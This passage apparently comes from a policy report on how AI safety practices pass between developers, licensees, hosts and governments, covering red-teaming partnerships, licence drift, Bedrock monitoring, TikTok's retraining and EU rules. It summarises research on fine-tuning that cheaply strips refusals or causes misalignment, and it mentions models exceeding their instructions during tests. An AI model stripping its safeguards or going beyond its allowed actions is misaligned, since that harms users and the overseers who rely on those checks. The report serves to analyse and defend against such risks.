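Singapore has also worked with the developers directly, through its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*, by the American developer Anthropic, describes a joint project to red-team models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay on subjects that matter to Singaporeans. IMDA planned to use Anthropic's models and research tools to develop methods suited to the country's languages and cultures, according to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive. Anthropic also benefited, since it could not easily write a good Tamil test alone.

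IMDA later ran a larger red-teaming exercise with nine partner institutes, described in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*. Participants from across Asia and the Pacific tested four models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. The models were Anthropic's Claude and one each from Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore. The exercise is good evidence that IMDA can organise red-teaming itself, but weaker evidence that Anthropic taught it how, because IMDA also worked with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that specialises in public red-teaming. A change in how Anthropic trains or tests Claude in these languages would suggest that Anthropic also learned from IMDA.

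On 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. Malay Mail (2026) lists three areas of work: technical research on AI safety and security, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access to models. TechNode Global's fuller account includes work on multilingual safety and a joint white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could access frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. The partners may also pass what they learn to other organisations.

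That last provision could spread methods well beyond the two of them, but so far they have adopted methods only in a written agreement. A published benchmark would be a first result, and a much better one would be Microsoft doing more work on a product because it failed that benchmark. IMDA is also due to develop multilingual safety benchmarks with Google, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*. With three large American developers as partners, IMDA is in a position to pass tests from one to another, whether the tests are good or bad.

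### Does a shared evaluator spread faults?

A commercial evaluator can also carry methods between developers. When several developers hire the same firm, each gets its staff's prompting skill and judgement as well as its files, whereas a download provides only the files. The firm can also use what it learns from testing one developer's model to improve its test of the next. METR's advice seems to have spread the common elements of safety frameworks in a similar way. However, developers that rely on an outside evaluator may not learn to do the work themselves, as with the car makers that bought in their gearboxes.

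Suppose three developers need a test of hacking ability, and any evaluator's set-up has a 10% chance of containing a serious unnoticed fault. If each developer hires a different evaluator, there is a 27% chance that at least one test is faulty and a 0.1% chance that all three are. If they share one evaluator, both chances are 10%. Sharing therefore reduces the chance of any developer having a faulty test but makes it a hundred times more likely that all three do. It also removes the comparison that exposed Singapore's bug in 2024. Three developers with the same faulty test would get consistent results, which might reassure them.

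Irregular, a security firm, tests models for several developers, and in 2026 both Meta and Google linked incidents during testing to its evaluations. That is a reason to examine what the two customers shared, but it doesn't prove that Irregular spread a fault between them. An incident in an outside test may come from the evaluator's environment, from the access the developer gave the model, or from a model that went beyond its instructions in a sound environment. A firm that tests dangerous capabilities for many customers will also see more incidents than other firms, whoever is to blame.

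To separate these explanations, an investigator would want to know whether the tests used the same environment and settings, and whether other customers ran them without trouble. If a single mistake in a shared environment caused several incidents, the supplier did spread the mistake, but it could also fix it for every customer at once, which separate evaluators could not do. To get this benefit with less risk, developers could check for themselves what a test environment can reach before they put a model in it, and pay a second evaluator to repeat part of the work.

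### Testing between developers

Developers can also run their own safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Both companies are American, so the pilot was not a cross-border partnership, but it addressed the problem of choosing which threats to test for. A company's tests reflect the dangers its own staff have thought of, and a competitor's staff will have thought of some others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives this as a main reason for such testing.

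Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, which could make joint safety work legally awkward. The work can involve exchanging commercially sensitive information, and an agreement to hold back a model that fails a test might look like an agreement to restrict output. Anthropic has asked regulators to say what they would permit. In the meantime, a company's lawyers will probably prefer the testing that requires the least sharing. In this kind of testing, one company runs its own questions on a model that the other has already released, so the results come too late to affect the first release.

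The two companies held talks again in 2026, and that autumn there were reports of a joint standards body. These reports are not yet evidence of a shared practice. For that, the body would have to publish a test, and a developer would have to change a release because of the result. The body would also have to standardise more than the questions. In 2024 the three institutes had the same maths problems, and two of them used the same worked examples, but they had not agreed on how long an answer could be.

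## Does safety travel with a licensed model?

A test result describes a model together with the filters and settings used during the test. If a licensee gets the model without those filters, or changes the model, the result no longer applies.

A licensee can receive up to three kinds of safety measure. *Trained behaviour*, such as refusing to explain how to make a poison, is stored in the model's weights and transfers with them. *Outside safeguards* are the programs and people around a model, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers or a team that watches for suspicious accounts. *Rules of use* are the terms in a licence or policy that forbid, for example, fraud or military work.

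| | Developer's online service | Copy hosted by another firm | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Arrives, and the developer can update it | Arrives in the version that the host runs | Arrives, but anyone can change it |
| Outside safeguards | The developer runs them | The host or its customer has to supply them | None, unless the user adds some |
| Rules of use | The developer can close an account | The host can close an account | A text file, which the licensor can enforce only in court |

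Even a close partner may get little beyond the first row of the table, which is why Microsoft had to add its own filters to Bing Chat. A firm that downloads weights has to do the same work, often with no safety team and nobody who would notice if it skipped the work.

### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Late in a model's training, developers usually reward it for refusing harmful requests. This makes refusals more likely but leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still hold much of the chemistry.

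Ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as safety training but doesn't reward the model for keeping its old refusals. If every new example shows the model doing what a user asked, the model becomes more likely to comply in general. A company that only wants to improve a model's Japanese can therefore remove some refusals by accident. It probably won't notice, because the model's Japanese scores will go up.

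Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals deliberately or by accident. They removed most of the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, with ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though by less.

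Later work found that the damage can spread well beyond the subject of the new examples. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as wrong medical answers, and asked them open-ended questions about other subjects. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. Some, for instance, recommended harming people or expressed a desire for power over them. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

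In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned fifteen open-weight models from American, Chinese and French developers on just one prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. They rewarded each model for complying, then tested the models on other harmful requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13% of these before the fine-tuning and 93% afterwards, across 44 categories of harm, most of them unrelated to fake news.

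These researchers were trying to remove the safeguards, so their figures show what a determined licensee could do rather than what a typical one does. The models they tested were far smaller than the largest open-weight ones, and neither study covered GLM 5.3, the Chinese model that Amazon now hosts. Fine-tuning a larger model costs more, but developers train its refusals in much the same way, so a licensor would be unwise to rely on a model's size to protect its safeguards.

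A licensor can respond by testing the model in the worst state a licensee could put it in. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak, so a 2026 model could fail the same test.

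Another approach is to keep a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. Filtering training data thus seems to hold up better than refusal training once a model is licensed. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool could find and add that information itself.

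### How often licence terms survive

A licence might make up for some of this by forbidding uses that the model no longer refuses, but only if its rules reach whoever is using the model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open models, and GitHub is a site where programmers share code.

Jewitt and colleagues collected details of 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and picked 9,112 popular ones with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub for Python files that named these models and checked that the code actually ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. That left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects. They used a scanning program to read each project's licence files and compared the project's licence with the model's.

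Of 362,424 links between a model and a project with known licences, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's terms. In 84.9% of these conflicts, the model had a licence written for machine learning, which often restricts what people may use the model for, and the project had a *permissive* licence, which allows almost anything. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences led to a project that kept a licence of that kind.

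The 35.5% rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules to the same links, the rate was 3.2%, and under rules from an earlier academic study it was 1.1%. Those rules mostly ignore the special terms of machine-learning licences, which commonly require a project to include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Excluding the main type of conflict lowers the rate under the new rules to about 5%.

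Another reason to treat the high figure as an upper estimate is that many projects probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model when someone runs the program. Their authors never distribute the weights themselves, so they could argue that the duty to pass on the terms does not apply. The 0.4% is more troubling than the legal count, because a user who reads only the project's licence will not learn that the model's developer has forbidden uses such as fraud.

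Terms also disappear when someone fine-tunes a model and publishes the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of original models on Hugging Face with those of their derivatives. Google's Gemma licence has rules on how the models may be used, including one on sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which are permissive and have no such rules. The study attributes the general drift towards permissive licences to developers feeling pressure to be open more strongly than they fear being sued. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, since choosing a licence on Hugging Face takes a few seconds and MIT is a familiar name.

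Both studies measure licence labels, but a project may follow or break the rules whether or not its licence includes them. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing another licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. That change would take little effort and wouldn't in itself make projects follow the rules, but it would at least let the next user see what the rules are.

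### GLM 5.3 on Amazon's cloud

Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, reached American customers through Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 6 October 2026, AWS announced that it was offering Zhipu's GLM 5.3 on Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. Zhipu told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that AWS shares revenue with it based on how much customers use the model. Both companies therefore earn more when customers use the model more, even if they misuse it.

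The model comes to Bedrock with whatever refusals Zhipu trained into it. AWS's *Z.AI* describes it as an open-weight model for programming and long engineering tasks but does not mention safety tests.

Filtering is mostly up to the customer. AWS sells a set of filters called Guardrails, which it says can work with any model and block "up to 88%" of harmful content. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the customer chooses how strict to make the filters for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to trick the model. This is reasonable because a bank's chatbot and a novelist's writing tool need different settings, but it also lets a customer who might misuse the model decide how strict its filters are.

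AWS can also monitor for misuse itself. According to the October 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may use automated systems to find breaches of its own rules or the developer's. It keeps extra records for some models:

| Models on Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days, with possible human review of flagged traffic |
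| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | No extra records |
| GLM 5.3 | No extra records listed |

Some large customers can get exemptions from the requirements in the first two rows. The third row suggests that GLM's country of origin is not the reason for its lighter treatment, since OpenAI's open-weight models get it too. One plausible explanation is that extra monitoring on Bedrock would achieve little if a malicious customer could download the same weights and run them elsewhere. Another is that developers of closed models can demand monitoring as a condition of supplying them, while AWS can offer an open-weight model without the developer's help.

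AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into a model and for what comes out. If AWS suspects a breach, it may e-mail the customer for an explanation and can suspend access. The published terms give Zhipu no part in this. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to share statistics on harmful content with a model's developer, but the October version omits this. Zhipu may therefore learn less about how people abuse its model on Bedrock than it would from its own service. The contract between the companies could provide for more.

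Still, a hosted copy comes with more protection than a download. Under the June wording, AWS ran automated tests on models that customers fine-tuned on Bedrock, and could fail the fine-tuning job if a model's answers breached the developer's terms. Nobody runs such tests for a company that fine-tunes GLM on its own machines. AWS's rules of use may also be stricter than Zhipu's. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reports that Zhipu released a smaller related model under the MIT licence. If GLM 5.3 has the same licence, AWS's rules would be the only ones on use.

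udn's *智譜GLM-5.3在亞馬遜上架 開啟海外收入分成合作模式* reports that corporate buyers' demands over data security, compliance and liability could slow the model's use in large-scale products abroad. If they do, buyers may persuade Zhipu or AWS to publish more than either has so far.

Several American firms build on Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. The examples come from a seven-month investigation by two Republican committee chairmen, who want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems. In their report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, they warn that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This could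 happen with any model, so licensees have reason to run their own tests whoever trained the original.

### TikTok's American algorithm

TikTok's American licensee is supposed to change the recommendation algorithm it receives. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had to give up control of the American app or face a ban, because US officials feared that the Chinese government could use it to collect data or influence what Americans see. In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over American users' data, content moderation and the algorithm, which ByteDance licensed to it.

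According to Mynavi News' *TikTok、米国事業の移管を完了 規制対応で統治枠組み再構築、CapCutなども対象* (2026), the American firms Oracle and Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15% of TikTok's US business, and ByteDance owns 19.9%. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the US business's seven-member board.

The venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, then test and update it in Oracle's US cloud. *TikTok launches new entity to avert US ban* (Nkhwashu, 2026) reported that Oracle would review the source code, and that outside experts would audit and certify the data protection and cybersecurity programme against recognised standards. The venture would also set its own moderation rules and publish transparency reports.

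The public descriptions of the retraining don't specify whether the venture is fine-tuning ByteDance's existing model on American data or training a new one from scratch. Fine-tuning would probably preserve some of the old model's behaviour, good or bad. Training from scratch would discard what the old model had learned, but the venture may keep ByteDance's code and choice of goals, such as how much to value the time people spend watching.

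The change could also remove safeguards. An algorithm that had learned not to recommend self-harm videos to teenagers might start recommending some of them, just as a language model loses refusals. ByteDance's engineers would be the obvious people to ask, but the 2024 law behind the deal bans any operational relationship with them, including cooperation on running the algorithm. The ban protects the app from Chinese influence, but it also prevents the contact through which tacit knowledge normally passes. Staff who moved to the venture brought some of that knowledge with them. Its chief executive, Adam Presser, used to run operations and trust and safety at TikTok, and its security chief worked on protecting American data while ByteDance owned the app.

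The fullest official account comes from the US Justice Department, which had to decide whether federal employees could use the new app on their work devices. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded in July that they could. One of its reasons was that ByteDance no longer "developed" the app, since the venture was retraining the algorithm. Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) cancelled the ban on government devices in August, based on that opinion.

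The opinion's account of the safeguards comes from a letter of 6 March by the venture's own general counsel. The opinion cites no inspection of the algorithm, and it does not name the auditors or report what they found. The Justice Department's lawyers had to interpret a statute, and they acknowledged that different facts could undermine their reading. Two federal decisions therefore relied on the retraining without any published evidence that someone outside the venture had checked it.

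Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, asked for such evidence in May. According to CNA's *US senator presses TikTok US joint venture and Oracle on user data*, he asked how the venture was preventing manipulation of the algorithm and what terms governed Oracle's review of the source code. Neither company immediately responded to reporters, and Congress had not held a hearing on the deal.

| Claim | What is public | Independent check |
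|---|---|---|
| ByteDance holds under 20% | Ownership shares and board | The President approved the structure in advance |
| Data stays in Oracle's cloud | The general counsel's letter and the launch announcement | Outside audits promised, no published result |
| The algorithm has been retrained | The letter describes retraining as under way | No published result |
| Oracle reviews the source code | The launch announcement | Oracle is also a part-owner |

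Oracle both reviews the code and owns 15% of the venture. It knows the systems well and would suffer if a scandal broke, which gives it some reason to be thorough. But a serious fault in the code would also reduce the value of its stake, which could give it a reason to play the fault down. The Attorney General may be another check, because the House Republican Policy Committee says that office represents the US government under the agreement that governs the deal. If the Attorney General can demand the code reviews and audit reports, the government may know far more than it has published.

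### What EU law adds

Under a private licence, the licensor can write rules but often can't see who breaks them, the host disclaims responsibility for what customers do, and the firm that changes the model may have no duty to test it again. The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on some of these firms, wherever they are based, if their models reach the EU market.

Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, usually the developer. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model also poses *systemic risk*, and the provider must meet much stricter requirements.

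| Firm | When duties apply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original provider | Training above about 10²³ operations | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| Original provider, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus evaluations, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity |
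| Host | Hosting alone does not make it a provider | None of the provider's duties |
| Modifier | The change takes more than a third of the original's training computation | The provider's duties for the change, plus the systemic-risk duties if the original posed systemic risk |

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties in the top row unless they pose systemic risk. Because the exemption is for models that developers give away, Zhipu's revenue share with Amazon might make the exemption harder to claim, although the free download supports its claim.

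GLM 5.3 may be above or below the higher threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. GLM 5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so Zhipu would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens. Leading developers now train on roughly that many, and later stages of training also count. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. If GLM 5.3 poses systemic risk, Zhipu has to evaluate it and report serious incidents, but it would depend on AWS or its customers to hear about many of them.

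The threshold for modifiers has little to do with safety. Suppose a company fine-tunes GLM 5.3 on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, which could easily be enough to remove its refusals. By the same estimate, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lowest threshold in the guidelines, which applies when a modifier can't find out how much computation went into an ordinary model, is a third of 10²³ operations. The company would use about 14,000 times less, so it would not become a provider of the model.

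A firm that fine-tunes a licensed model might have duties beyond the AI Act's rules for models. The Act also bans some uses of AI and regulates high-risk products such as hiring software, whichever model they contain. Ordinary criminal and liability law applies too. But if a firm publishes a fine-tuned chatbot for general use, the fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals, and the Act's rules for models might not require the firm to check whether it had.

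EU law therefore fills the gap mainly by requiring the developer of a very large model to test it before others receive it. The Commission has been able to fine such developers since August 2026, which gives them a reason to consider what licensees might do to their models. A rule for modifiers could instead apply to anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model, requiring them to rerun the original developer's refusal tests and report the change in the score. This would take an afternoon for a small model if the original developer had published the tests.

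## When do partners withhold safety knowledge?

A developer usually knows more about how its model fails than any firm that licenses or hosts it. For instance, it may know which prompts defeat the model's refusals and which filters stop those prompts. A partner would find this knowledge useful, but the developer has several reasons to keep it private.

Partners may withhold safety knowledge that makes models more capable or reveals their weaknesses. Testers tell a model to reason step by step so that they can see the most dangerous things it can do, and the same instruction helps it with ordinary work. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps a host block them, but a thief could use the list against every copy of the model. A safety method may also be a commercial advantage. If a developer has spent years on a filter that stops dangerous requests without annoying honest customers,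 it won't want to give that filter to a partner with a competing chatbot. Export law may also forbid a transfer that both firms want.

A contract deals with only part of this problem. A company can sue a partner that copies its filter, and a court can estimate the lost sales, but no court can make the partner's engineers forget how to get better results out of a model.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

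Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons decades ago. A *permissive action link* keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Each nuclear power would like its rivals to have these locks, because a rogue officer on the other side could start a war that neither government wanted. But a government that explains how its locks work may also have to reveal how its weapons work.

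In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the US shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not with others. He argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. An engineer can explain a simple device in a document or a speech, and the other side can then build its own, so the helper reveals little beyond the idea. A complex device involves tacit knowledge, so scientists from the two countries have to work together. They see each other's facilities and ask questions that are hard to answer without describing the weapon. Governments will accept that risk only if their scientists already trust each other to some degree, and that trust takes years to build.

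The early locks on nuclear weapons were simple, so the US was able to share basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s without revealing sensitive information about the weapons themselves. Some of this sharing was public. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the devices in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. Later locks sit deep inside the warhead, so an engineer can hardly explain why they are difficult to bypass without explaining the warhead too.

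The US did not share the locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with other security measures. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the nuclear cases to AI, attributes both failures partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. Official US-Chinese work on nuclear security has stopped, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, still brought experts from the two countries together in July 2026.

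American and Russian scientists managed to share more complex work. From 1994 they collaborated on storing nuclear material safely and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed security rules beforehand and mostly exchanged procedures and general techniques rather than designs. The two countries also had some experience of working together from the Cold War, when they collaborated on methods for measuring nuclear tests.

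Ding used archives and interviews to test his explanation against political ones. If countries mainly helped their friends, the US should have been more willing to help Pakistan, a partner in its war in Afghanistan, than it was to help the Soviet Union in 1962. If fear of an accident or theft were enough, the US should have given Pakistan the locks, because American officials were very worried about militants getting hold of Pakistan's weapons.

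Two other explanations for the Pakistani case are harder to dismiss. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars the US from helping Pakistan, or any other country outside the five recognised nuclear powers, to acquire nuclear weapons. Lawyers could disagree about whether supplying locks counts as help. American policymakers also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it could control them better. Either concern might have stopped the transfer even if the locks had been simple.

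Ding's argument rests on only a few cases, and the US is the helper in all of them. Between 1962 and the 1990s the locks became more complex, the treaty came into force and the Soviet Union collapsed, so nobody can isolate the effect of complexity. Much of the record is also still secret. The argument seems sound as an account of one serious obstacle, but it is weaker for predicting which transfers will succeed.

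Joint work is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge, but it also gives a partner the most chances to learn things the developer wants to hide. An AI developer may therefore be more guarded in a joint venture than under a licence, even though its staff are in a better position to teach.

### Which AI safety work is easiest to share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at four kinds of joint work and four risks of each. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere or help a rival in particular to catch up. It could also expose other secrets, such as details of a country's power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software.

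| Joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

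*Protocols* are written procedures and standards, such as a safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what all parties already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own industries.

*Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Partners can decide in advance what each will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector might still notice what security systems a data centre has. A partner might also build a flaw into the verification tools that later lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing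 the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

*Infrastructure* covers both software and computers. Sharing a testing program like Inspect carries little risk, but a partner could use a shared computing cluster to train a dangerous model.

*Evaluations* are sensitive mainly when they cover weapons or cyberattacks. These tests require specialist knowledge and prompting techniques that bring out a model's full ability. A good test also lets anyone trying to build a dangerous capability measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers are much easier to share.

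Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together, but they do not advise against the other two. None of their sixteen risk ratings is above moderate. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they do not cover the benefits of working together.

The safety knowledge that is most valuable to a partner can also be risky to share. In the safety institutes' 2024 exercise, the American team's skill with prompts raised a model's score. Testers in other countries would want to learn that skill, but Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of knowledge sensitive. Without that skill, a partner could receive every protocol a developer has and still be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous.

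Verification's high ranking also needs a qualification, because building a check into a chip is harder than checking a number that both sides have agreed to disclose. Engineers would need detailed knowledge of the chip's design and, by Ding's argument, would have to work closely together to get the check right. Some proposed devices avoid part of the problem by working independently of the chip's design, though the technology is at an early stage.

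Rivals already share a good deal openly. Researchers in the US and China write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries, including some on safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced a way of building very deep neural networks that developers around the world adopted. Many people would count that as a success for international research, but it is also an example of what a cautious government fears, because work in a shared laboratory can improve rivals' AI too.

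### RAND's more cautious view

RAND advises the US to engage with China on AI safety but suggests that avoiding technical subjects may be safer. It prefers to discuss risk management, "red lines" for dangerous abilities, incident reporting and how to run safety institutes.

Its examples show why technical safety work is hard to separate from progress in AI. Developers can use human ratings to train a model to refuse harmful requests, or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can become training material for a hacking model. Even *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, has occasionally given researchers ideas for more efficient designs, which would help developers who can't buy the best chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls.

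Safer technology can also encourage riskier use. Suppose an AI system has a 4% chance per year of causing a serious accident in each military unit that uses it. A safety technique from abroad halves the chance to 2%, and the army now trusts the system enough to install it in three units instead of one. The expected number of accidents rises from 0.04 to 0.06 a year, even though the technique works. With two units, it would have stayed at 0.04. RAND's concern about this is reasonable, but its commentary has no data on how much more widely anyone would use a safer system.

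RAND raises the counterargument that Chinese researchers are highly skilled and will probably discover most of the same methods eventually, so withholding them only causes a delay. It replies that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress becomes much faster. That may be true for a method that greatly improves models, but withholding one that mainly prevents accidents leaves everyone exposed to accidents for a few months longer and gains the US very little.

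The US could also learn from China's non-technical work. When RAND published its commentary, all three Chinese AI regulations in force required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that their American counterparts lacked.

RAND agrees with Bucknall and colleagues on incident reporting and other protocols, but not on verification, much of which is technical. Companies may find it hard to keep protocols separate from technical work. A host can report that a model attacked a system it was not supposed to touch without revealing anything secret, but explaining why it happened and how to prevent it requires a technical discussion. Two American satellite companies got into serious trouble for helping a Chinese partner answer such questions about a rocket in 1996.

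### The Long March accident review

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over at launch and crashed 22 seconds later, destroying a nearby village. The official death toll was six, though other estimates reach 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. This was the third failed launch of an American-built satellite on a Long March rocket in just over three years, and insurers demanded an independent review before they would cover more launches.

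The Chinese state launch company invited a senior Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, along with European and retired experts. The group met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing and toured Chinese test facilities.

The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The reviewers thought this did not fully explain the flight data. They identified two other places where the fault might be, and recommended testing all three explanations. The Chinese engineers ran the tests and traced the failure instead to an amplifier in another part of the unit. The reviewers also recommended stricter quality control and raised concerns about safety at the launch site.

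This was a good accident review, but engineers who improve a satellite launcher can use the same methods on a missile. Loral had no licence for the review, and in May 1996 it sent the Chinese company a report of about 200 pages without showing it to the US government first. A Defense Department analyst learned of it from a trade newspaper. The government told both companies to stop, and a third round of meetings never took place.

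The Defense Department concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation by providing a *defense service*, a legal term for help with military equipment, without a licence. In 1998 a team from several agencies reviewed the earlier assessments and found that the report might have helped China find the fault sooner and could make its rockets more reliable. The team worried most that Chinese engineers had been exposed to Western methods of diagnosing failures, which they could use in all their rocket and missile programmes.

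The companies saw it differently. Loral's lawyers reported that its staff had acted in good faith and that the harm to US interests appeared minimal. Hughes found that its employees had made no unauthorised export. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Loral arms technology exports lead to $20 million government fine*, Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, said that the company had tried to remove sensitive material from the report, that an employee had sent it by mistake, and that Loral had disclosed the incident immediately and voluntarily. The Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* reports that both companies told the press they had never hidden their help. It adds that the Commerce Department's licences for three satellites had not required a Defense Department monitor.

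The claim of openness is believable, because a newspaper could write about the review while it was going on. The word "voluntarily" is more doubtful, because Loral made its formal disclosure in June, after the analyst had telephoned and the State Department had written to the company. Even an honest mistake in sending the report would not explain why Loral held the earlier meetings without a licence.

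Loral settled in January 2002 without admitting or denying the charges. It accepted a $20 million penalty, part of which it could spend on compliance, and agreed to appoint an outside official to oversee its work with China. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing's satellite business agreed to pay $32 million over 123 charges, which also covered an earlier launch failure, according to SpaceNews.

It is unclear how much the review helped China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, at least three classified studies reportedly found that the review harmed US security, and China later reported 28 successful launches in a row. But Chinese engineers already had good reason to improve their rockets after three failures, and nobody can tell how many of those launches would have failed without the Americans' advice. Penalties this large will probably lead companies' engineers to consult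 a lawyer before helping a foreign partner that has had an accident.

### What export law covers

In its consent agreement with the U.S. Department of State, Loral accepted that the government can control a defense service even if the company uses only information in the public domain. Companies that share only public information may therefore still need a licence, because the rules cover the help itself. For example, an American engineer may need one to repair a foreign missile using only published textbooks.

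Most AI safety work is not a defense service, because commercial chatbots are not military equipment. But a company that helped a foreign army test an AI system for choosing targets could need a licence, even if the same test on a commercial chatbot was unregulated.

The Commerce Department's export rules for civilian technology with military uses generally depend on what the information is about, not on whether its purpose is safety. They usually exempt published information and research that scientists intend to publish. A test of whether a chatbot invents facts is therefore unlikely to need a licence, but a private test that contains instructions for producing a controlled pathogen could need one. The rules also cover details of how to design or make advanced chips, which could affect work on verification devices. The department no longer enforces a control on model weights, so a commercial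 model's weights are less restricted than some of the knowledge a company might use to test it.

Partners can also break export controls without sending anything abroad. If an American developer shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law generally treats that as an export to the engineer's country. Secondments and joint teams are therefore legally riskier than e-mailing a published checklist, although people learn more from working together.

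China has restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology since 2020, which gave the Chinese government a say over TikTok's algorithm. A Chinese developer might need government approval to explain such a system to a foreign partner, including how to make it safer.

### Can partners share methods without results?

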